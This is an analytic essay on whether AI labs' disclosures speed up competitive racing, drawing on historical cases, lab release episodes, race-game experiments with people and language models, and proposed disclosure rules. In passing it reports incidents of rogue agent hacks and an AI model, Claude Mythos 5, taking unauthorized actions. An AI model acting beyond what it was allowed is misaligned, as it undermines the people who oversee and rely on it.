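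Announcing restraint may not help if rivals don't believe it. The United States publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program in the 1970s, and many of its scientists assumed the Americans were doing the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project's physicists, cited a rival's potential to catch up as a reason for favoring performance over safety.

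### Races fed by open demonstration

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Both superpowers had announced satellite plans two years earlier, so the launch surprised the public more than it surprised American officials. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the agency now called DARPA, and had passed a law to fund science education. It also hurried to launch its own satellite. In December a Vanguard rocket that engineers had meant as a test vehicle exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. The Army then launched a satellite at the end of January, less than four months after Sputnik, which it could do only because it had been flying a suitable rocket since 1956.

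Stalin's reaction to the American bomb is a better test of whether publicity matters, because spies had been telling him about its development for years. The Soviet project remained fairly small until August 1945, when he gave it top priority two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima. That fits the idea that public news has more influence than private news, but Hiroshima also proved that the bomb worked, and the end of the war freed the people and money to build one.

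ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 is the best-known AI example. In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google learned from the release that large numbers of people would use a chatbot even though it often made things up, and that its own search business might suffer. It can't have learned much about the technology, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, and it had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

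There is unusually direct evidence that Google became less cautious. In January 2023 the Times described an internal Google presentation that included a fast track for fairness and ethics reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. ChatGPT wasn't the only pressure on Google, because Microsoft was about to put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. The Times also reported that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out partly because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. So the race, which people usually trace to ChatGPT's public release, began partly with a guess about rivals' undisclosed work.

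Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back from release and used it for safety research. It began selling access in March 2023, after a rival's launch. Its stated reason was that Claude was by then closer to what the public already had, so a release would do less to speed up the field. A company that simply wanted to catch up might have given the same reason.

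The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, along with the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched its o3-mini model on January 31, but it had announced the model in December and already planned to launch it around the end of January, so the timing is weak evidence of a reaction to R1. OpenAI's decision in February to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 did, is more plausibly an effect of R1. A lab that feels threatened can also try to slow its rival down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that R1 roughly followed the existing trend of falling costs, and he called for tighter controls on exporting chips to China.

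### Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's access program

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could fix their software, and that it didn't plan a general release. The company also published benchmark scores. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that could later prove what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

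A week later, OpenAI expanded its own program for security professionals to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tier could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic.

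But OpenAI had launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program on February 5. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) already offered selected users more permissive models and said the company expected to change the program as it learned from early participants. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Altman had called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was "finalizing" a cybersecurity product (*Scoop*, 2026).

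OpenAI may still have been responding to Anthropic. Rivals had known about Mythos since at least March 26, when Fortune (2026) reported on draft documents that Anthropic had accidentally left in public view, and Anthropic confirmed that the model was "a step change". OpenAI therefore had 19 days to react, which is probably enough to adapt an existing model and loosen the rules for access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) attributes the change to the company's own coming models. It doesn't mention Anthropic, but it objects to arrangements that "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which seems aimed at Anthropic's handpicked list. Ding notes that Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing", but concludes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

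OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 to about April 23, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Security testing suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The order of events is misleading, because no lab could have trained such a model in 16 days, and Axios had already mentioned it on April 9 under its code name, Spud. The similar results mostly show that the two labs were already close before the announcement. OpenAI may have brought the launch forward, but no public evidence shows that it did.

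The announcement also led to some cooperation. Google, a direct competitor, was one of the launch partners, though it had its own software to protect. In October Anthropic introduced a three-tier access program that looks a lot like OpenAI's. If the labs were copying each other, they copied safeguards as well as capabilities. However, Anthropic had already promised a program of this kind in April.

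### A rumor about the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard a rumor on September 1, 2026 that others had solved two of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, and that it began trying to solve all the open ones the same day. The rumor concerned Anthropic's models. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

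OpenAI ran groups of AI agents on several problems at once. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, the problem of whether the motion of a viscous fluid can break down. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the start. The effort used about 300 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time.

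The rumor was wrong, because Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. As with the missile gap, an exaggerated report of a rival's progress led to a real advance by the other side. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Bubeck emphatically denied that the two mathematicians' work had influenced the proof. That dispute is about credit and doesn't affect OpenAI's own account of why it began working on the problem.

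The rumor explains why OpenAI's effort began on September 1 and possibly why it was so large, but OpenAI might well have solved the problem later that fall without it. OpenAI says it was also inspired by a jump in the abilities of a new internal model, which it had been training since August 28. A company with a model like that would surely have tried it on famous problems before long.

There is no sign that OpenAI cut safety work to do this. The company says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation throughout. But OpenAI had said on August 18 that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold after a security incident. It began training the new model ten days later, and the public record doesn't show whether this was one of those runs.

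### When delay followed

That incident was the hack of Hugging Face in July, which also hit four other services. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, and it slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

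Like other safety warnings, this one gave rivals reasons both to hold back and to hurry, but they didn't visibly hurry. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in mid-August to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, though the labs had no formal agreement. Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks.

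Anthropic may have paused for reasons other than OpenAI's restraint. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had had two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Its pause may well have begun before OpenAI announced one, in which case OpenAI's announcement could have encouraged Anthropic to talk about its pause without having caused it. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before release, which gave every lab a reason to wait.

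The lull ended in early September with Astra's release and the Navier–Stokes proof. Strikingly, the industry's broadest call for restraint followed within days, when the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk agreed an hour later, Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

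The four endorsements may also have had causes other than the demonstration. Congress was threatening to act with midterm elections 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The labs' own staff were also alarmed. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both companies kept releasing stronger models through November, so the endorsements are better evidence of what lab leaders thought it wise to say than of any change in pace.

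### The problem of inference

Labs now launch models so often that another launch will usually follow soon after any disclosure. If four rivals each released a major model every ten weeks and ignored each other, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one of them would launch within two weeks after any announcement. Since labs plan launches months ahead, o3-mini and GPT-5.5 are probably typical of the "responses" that reporters notice.

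Rivals may also advance together because they use the same chips, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. One lab may announce a discovery in April that another lab made in March. The other lab would then speed up because of its own results, but observers would wrongly attribute the speedup to the announcement.

People remember the episodes that ended in a scramble. Most changes at the top of Epoch AI's capability index caused no panic that anyone outside the labs heard about, and a list of famous cases omits nearly all of them. It also omits decisions to wait, which companies rarely announce. These omissions may make disclosure look more likely to cause racing than it is. But the record could also understate the effect of competition. A lab that has raced for months because it expects a rival's breakthrough has no need to change anything once the breakthrough is announced,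 so even a large effect might not be visible when the news arrives.

A lab can release a model sooner by testing it less, but it can also do so by taking computing power or staff from other projects. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had taken the lead, Altman declared his own code red and put off work on advertising to improve ChatGPT. He was responding to competition, but without any evident loss of safety. The Manhattan Project hurried more than any AI lab has, yet its physicists still checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Of the AI episodes above, only Google's fast track in 2023 comes with evidence that a company loosened its reviews.

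Executives' explanations of their motives help, but they choose them with an audience in mind. Altman's promise to bring releases forward reassured investors during a market panic, and a company accused of taking other people's ideas may prefer to say it acted out of curiosity.

### A study that could do better

A better study would look at plans instead of launches. Suppose a lab releases a model on May 17, some weeks after a rival's surprise announcement on April 7. Its internal schedule could have changed in very different ways:

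| | Training ends | Days of testing | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on April 6, if the lab later responded | May 1 | 30 | May 31 |
| New plan, with less testing | May 1 | 16 | May 17 |
| New plan, with more computing power | April 17 | 30 | May 17 |
| Plan on April 6, if the lab never responded | April 17 | 30 | May 17 |

An outsider sees the same launch date in the last three rows. Someone with dated copies of the schedule could tell at once whether the lab had reacted and whether safety had paid for it. (More computing power might still increase the danger by speeding up the whole field, so the study should record that as well.)

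Researchers would have to choose the disclosures by a fixed rule, such as every launch, leak, record score and safety warning from five named labs, so that obscure ones count as much as famous ones. They would ask forecasters beforehand what they expected from each disclosure, and measure surprise as the difference between the forecast and what was disclosed. Disclosures that matched the forecast would serve as the comparison group. Disappointing ones would be especially useful, because they would show whether labs slow down after a rival's failure as much as they speed up after its success.

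At regular intervals, each lab's systems would automatically save four things: how much computing power each project was getting, how many people worked on safety and on products, the planned dates of training runs and launches, and which tests had to be finished first. Saving would be automatic because a company could otherwise revise its stated reasons afterwards. In the Mythos case, researchers could compare OpenAI's plans from March 25, March 27, April 6 and April 8 to separate its reaction to the leak from its reaction to the official announcement. If they also knew when a rumor first reached a lab, they could check whether the lab reacted again once everyone knew, as the argument about public news predicts.

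The main difficulty is the small number of labs. Suppose planned launch dates shift for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 14 days. The study would then need about 120 responses to surprising news and another 120 to unsurprising news to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of five days. With five labs, each disclosure produces at most four responses, so the study would need at least 30 disclosures of each kind, and more in practice because labs that react to the same news also react to each other. A large effect would show up sooner, but finding nothing in the first few months would not show that disclosure is harmless.

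Zhang could study how drug companies respond to rivals partly because clinical trials leave a dated public record, but training runs leave no similar record. An outside evaluator with access like an employee's could collect labs' training schedules in confidence and publish only averages across labs, which would reveal much less than the details that Anthropic had METR redact. The labs would have to agree to this before the next surprise from a rival, since nobody can reconstruct afterwards what a company was actually planning beforehand.

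## What people and AI models do in experimental races

In an experiment, unlike in a real race, researchers control what each player learns and record every choice. The players are mostly students or online volunteers with a few pounds at stake, so their behavior is only a rough guide to what companies would do.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

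The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. The loser got no prize but faced no risk of a setback. After every round, each player saw the other's move and progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's taste for gambling to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. People played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, although the earlier calculation for this game put the switch from Unsafe to Safe between them, at a risk of about 66%.

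At a maximum risk of 10%, the rate was 64%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing how people behaved in the others, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% risk level. The difference between risk levels is not statistically significant in the main regressions, which control for nationality.

### Reacting to a rival's last move

Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. They estimate the odds of an Unsafe choice, which is the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of choosing Safe. For players who had just played Safe themselves and were about level in the race, the odds were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (a coefficient of 0.607). Such a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent would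 have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

Being ahead had the opposite effect when both players had just chosen Safe. Each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296).

These findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their hypotheses had failed. Experimental data can be analyzed in many ways, and some patterns will look convincing by chance. Testing 20 effects that don't exist gives a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual test of significance. The reaction to the opponent's move passes easily (p = 0.002), and it fits many earlier experiments in which people copied their partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is probably real, though it may be smaller than the main estimate. In the preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds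 rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses significance.

The evidence about race position is much weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out each player's first move. It also applies only after both players have chosen Safe. In the simpler model, which averages over all situations, players who were ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe than players who were behind.

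Even the players' apparent reaction to the opponent may not be entirely causal. The experimenters didn't assign moves at random, so the opponent's Unsafe move in round six may itself be a response to something that happened in round three. In a cleaner test, a computer would choose the opponent's moves at random, and the players would know this.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The prompt described the current state of the race, including the maximum risk and both players' previous moves. The table compares the models with the people in the original experiment.

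| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Its position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Opponent's last move, narrowly |
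| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did but hardly responded to its opponent, so players with similar averages can behave very differently. People also varied more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into 11 common patterns of play, and people used all 11, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

Because each model played a copy of itself, it is hard to tell whether it was reacting to its opponent. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe on nearly every move at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and so did its opponent. The opponent's last move therefore predicted Claude's next move, even if the opponent's moves had no effect on Claude's choices.

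The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for gambling made almost no difference to their play.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that isn't one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, and the seven may have followed the game much better than Qwen did, but their moves alone don't show that they understood the race.

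In further games with three, four and five copies of a model, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano played it 84% to 87% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these games can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

### Role-playing exercises

Games with free-form rules are closer to real AI competition, but their results are much harder to interpret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually played the United States, China and a technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided their research effort among projects, and they could keep either choice secret.

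When all research was public, the companies "almost always" began racing. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI on the same final turn, for instance because one team's breakthrough had become public. Teams didn't hold back when research was secret either. They spied on each other and stole research, and in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke it. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

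Many of the players worked on AI or were training to, and some came from communities that worry a great deal about AI risk, yet even they didn't wait. The format may have encouraged this, because a game has to end, usually with a dice roll to decide whether the new system is safe, and a player who delays may miss that ending.

The study also has no control group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare how often companies raced when research was public with how often they raced when it was secret, so openness may have made no difference. Three of the four authors helped design the game, ran the sessions and judged what happened after each move. They filled out a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

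### Whether people use thresholds

Economists have tested global games more carefully, though with abstract choices instead of AI races. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) put students in groups of 15 and asked each to choose between options A and B. A paid a fixed amount. B paid a variable amount, Y, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose B. In a typical version, A paid 20, and when Y was 50, B paid off if at least eight people chose it.

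In some sessions everyone knew Y exactly, and in the others each student saw a private number within 10 of Y. Holding back from a race resembles B, because it is worthwhile only if enough other labs hold back too.

People did use thresholds. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002), a longer working version of the study, 92% of strategies fit a sensible threshold, meaning the student chose A below some value and B above it. Most students did this in the first round, and nearly all did by the end. Using a threshold doesn't require long chains of reasoning about other people's beliefs, since it is also the best response to someone who chooses at random.

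The thresholds themselves matched the theory less well:

| Fixed payment for A | Threshold when everyone knew Y | Threshold with private signals | Prediction for private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 |

When A paid 50, students were much more willing to rely on each other than the theory predicts. Common information made them slightly more willing still, and across all sessions it lowered the threshold by 2.45 points on a scale of 80. If restraint is like B, common information slightly favored restraint in this experiment.

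When A paid 20 and everyone knew Y, the game had two equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76, so different groups could have behaved very differently. But thresholds varied only about as much between groups with common information as between groups with private signals. This is evidence against the idea that public information lets players jump unpredictably between equilibria, at least when nothing happens to trigger a jump.

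Experience had a bigger effect than information in one case. When A paid 20, thresholds were about 5 points lower in groups that had already played with A paying 50 than in groups that started at 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that students who had seen their group coordinate may have trusted the group more afterwards.

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found a larger departure from the theory. When private signals were very precise, players moved toward the outcome best for all of them instead of the risk-dominant one. If labs behaved the same way, accurate private information would be less of an obstacle to mutual restraint than the theory implies.

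### How much people rely on public news

*Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tests whether players give public news extra weight. Each player received a public signal and an equally precise private one. Players worked in pairs, and each chose a number that had to be close to an unknown true value, to their partner's number, or to both.

When only the true value mattered, players gave the public and private signals equal weight, as they should. When their partner's number mattered too, they relied more on the public signal, but less than the theory predicts. Their choices were closer to those of someone who thinks only two steps ahead. If matching the true value and matching the partner matter equally, the public signal should get 67% of the weight in equilibrium and 62.5% from a two-step thinker. Even when players only had to match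 each other, and could have done so perfectly by following the public signal, they gave their private signals some weight.

Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that people relied too much on private information when their payoff depended on what others did, but not when they decided alone.

These results suggest that publicity matters but has a smaller effect than the equations predict. In the earlier worked example, after an impressive launch, publicity raised the share of labs that race from 66% to 94%. With two-step thinking, each lab assumes that its rivals race whenever their best estimate of θ is above 1/2, and chooses its best response to that. The share with publicity is then 76% instead of 94%.

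Company boards may think further ahead than students, since they have more time and advisers, and more money at stake. They may also be less sure that their rivals think that far ahead.

### What carries over to AI labs

Unlike the risk in AI competition, the risk in the two-person race was private, and this difference affects the race's main result. If a disaster would hit both players, people might copy a rival's Unsafe move more readily, because holding back wouldn't remove the danger. Or they might become more cautious, if they thought their own restraint would bring the rival back to Safe play.

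Losing was also safe in the experimental race. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four simple strategies at the 90% risk level and found only one equilibrium, in which both players start Safe and then copy each other. Against an Unsafe rival, a player using this strategy ends up half a step behind and wins no prize, but faces no risk of a setback. In a real race, a lab that comes second may not escape a disaster caused by the winner.

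Most importantly, players always saw every move, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been safer with less information. It supports the claim that people respond to a rival's visible recklessness. Openness could therefore be harmful once someone has started racing, but it could also deter a player from racing if they expect the rival to do the same. The experiment also has no equivalent of a benchmark score or a breakthrough, which would reveal what a rival can do but not how carefully it is working.

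### The missing experiment

None of these experiments delivers the same news publicly to some groups and privately to others. Heinemann and colleagues come closest, but their common information was exact and their private information was noisy, so they changed precision and publicity together.

A better experiment would put people in groups of five and have them choose whether to race, with the payoffs from the worked example and a disaster that costs everyone money. Each player would first get a noisy private clue about θ. Some groups would get nothing more. In others, one randomly chosen player would also get a news report and learn that nobody else had seen it. In the remaining groups, the experimenter would read the same report aloud to everyone.

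If θ is 0.5 and the report puts it at 0.7, the model makes these predictions for players who have the clues described:

| What the player hears | Share that race if everyone plays the equilibrium | Share that race with two-step thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 50% | 50% |
| News that nobody else has | 66% | 66% |
| The same news, read aloud | 94% | 76% |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of the news itself, and the difference between the last two is the effect of making it public. About 30 independent decisions of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish 94% from 66%, but distinguishing 76% from 66% would take about 320 of each.

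Half of the sessions should use a report that makes racing look less attractive, because the theory predicts that public bad news will encourage restraint as strongly as public good news encourages racing. Another version could replace the report about θ with news of one player's progress, to see whether a large lead discourages the others or makes them hurry. Researchers could test the instructions on language models first, but they would need human participants to measure the effect, preferably including some who have worked at an AI lab.

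## Disclosure rules that could lower the risk

A disclosure rule has to specify what a lab reveals, to whom and when. Legislators, outside scientists and the people who defend computer networks need much of the same evidence that rivals would see, and a rule that slows the race by withholding that evidence from them could leave the public worse off. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test case for such rules.

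### What Anthropic redacted

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and Anthropic researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, a year at Anthropic now yields about 13 months of progress at the old rate, and at 2.9 it yields nearly three years. METR also used evidence that the public can't see, so outsiders can't check how it settled on a number in between.

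METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore lose more from the redactions. When evidence is clear, an honest evaluator's verdict is nearly as useful as the evidence itself, but here a second reader might have reached a different verdict.

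Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the details could speed up other labs, is plausible. A rival that copied a method for doubling the pace of research would go faster too, and restraint would become harder for everyone. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material described methods and how much only showed how far the company had got. By giving its reason, Anthropic also revealed to rivals that it has something worth finding. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

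Other labs may need some of this evidence for their own safety work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that labs learn about each other's practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Cotra adds that these documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

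On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, also requested the unredacted report. A week later, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calling this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's stated reason is a good argument against publication, but it applies to a confidential copy only if the committee might leak it.

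### Five rules compared

The four positions on disclosure lead to different rules:

| Rule | Likely effect on racing | Cost to public oversight | Who would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Exposes both sprints and restraint, but spreads methods | Very low | Those who think openness helps labs hold back, or that disclosure changes little |
| Report only to a regulator or evaluator | Gives rivals no cue to race, but no reassurance either | High | Those who think disclosure tips labs into racing, or that the channel matters |
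| Publish after a delay | Weakens both the cue and the reassurance | Moderate, and higher when progress is fast | Those who think disclosure tips labs into racing |
| State the hazard but not the lab's progress | Encourages caution if rivals can't infer the progress | Moderate to high | Those who think the effect depends on speaker and channel |
| Report on fixed dates | Removes the signal in choosing to speak | Low, except between dates | Those who think the channel matters, or that openness helps |

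The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes the most radical form of full publication. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, any AI researcher could see roughly what every other researcher can see and run any experiment the others can run. But this openness is part of an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Without such a deal, it would let every lab that wanted to overtake the leader learn the leader's methods.

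Cotra makes a more modest proposal, that outside investigators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind each conclusion. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described the methods but left out the code and prompts. With that kind of evidence, outside scientists could form their own view, and they have less to gain from speed than a lab's employees do. They could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

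Reports that go only to a regulator or evaluator avoid alerting rivals, and in Ding's model a confidential channel also makes public warnings safer. But the public then has to rely on whoever reviews them. METR's record suggests that this can work if the reviewer may publish its disagreements. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and its review also covered the redactions in the public version. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on automated research, didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing.

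Voluntary reporting also lets a lab choose when to take part. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

Delaying publication could help because leads in AI have been short. Suppose Anthropic had promised to publish the redacted evidence after six months. If rivals usually catch up in four, they will already have found the same methods or equally good ones, and will learn little from the publication. Meanwhile, the lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the evidence, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws, to prove later that it hadn't altered anything. But if AI advances at twice its old pace, six months bring as much progress as a year used to. Delayed evidence can show whether a lab and its evaluator were honest, but it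 comes too late for a decision about the model it describes. The delay also lengthens the monitoring lag, which makes secret sprints more attractive.

A summary might include only the hazard, such as current models' ability to find serious flaws in every major operating system, and omit which lab built the models and how it trained them. Rivals may still infer progress from it, because more advanced labs find more dangers. An evaluator could reveal less by reporting only that at least one of five labs has such a model. Labs without one would then know that a rival was ahead, but not which rival.

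Public summaries can also leave out the most important information. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

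Fixed reporting dates, such as the first day of every quarter, would keep rivals from wondering why a lab chose to report at a particular moment. They would also prevent the lab from publicizing its good quarters and staying silent about the others. If all labs published on the same day, each would see the others' restraint and know that the others had seen its own. However, simultaneous reports could start a rush if they showed that progress had become easier.

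Rivals will also react to what a scheduled report contains, as they did to compulsory public reports in Ding's example. Some dangers need to be reported before the end of the quarter, and an early report shows everyone that something unusual has happened.

A lab could follow different rules for different kinds of information. It could publish its pace of progress on fixed dates, report dangers to defenders immediately, and show its methods to an evaluator who publishes them once rivals have caught up. These rules are harder to apply in cases like Anthropic's, where the best evidence of pace may also reveal the methods.

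### Telling only some of the labs

A disclosure can go to some labs and not others. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, study this kind of partial publicity, in which an announcement reaches only some of the players. They use the setting in which Morris and Shin had found that more precise public information can do harm. They find that an authority there should always be as precise as it can, but in some cases should tell only part of the audience. Players who hear the news still learn the facts, but they rely on it less because they know that many others haven't heard it.

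The same idea works in the earlier example of an impressive launch, in which the private signals and the news were equally precise, θ was 0.5 and the news put it at 0.7. Suppose that a regulator instead gives the news privately to a random share of a large number of labs. Every lab knows how large the share is, but those left out don't learn what the news was. Solving the model again gives:

| Share of labs told | Share of those labs that race | Share of all labs that race |
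|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 54% |
| 50% | 74% | 62% |
| 80% | 85% | 78% |
| All | 94% | 94% |

Telling half of the labs instead of all of them cuts the increase in racing from 44 percentage points to 12. It equally weakens the effect of news that makes racing look less attractive. If the news put θ at 0.3, only 6% of labs would race if all of them heard it, compared with 38% if half of them did. A regulator that used this model would tell as few labs as possible about evidence that progress is getting easier, and tell all of them about evidence of danger.

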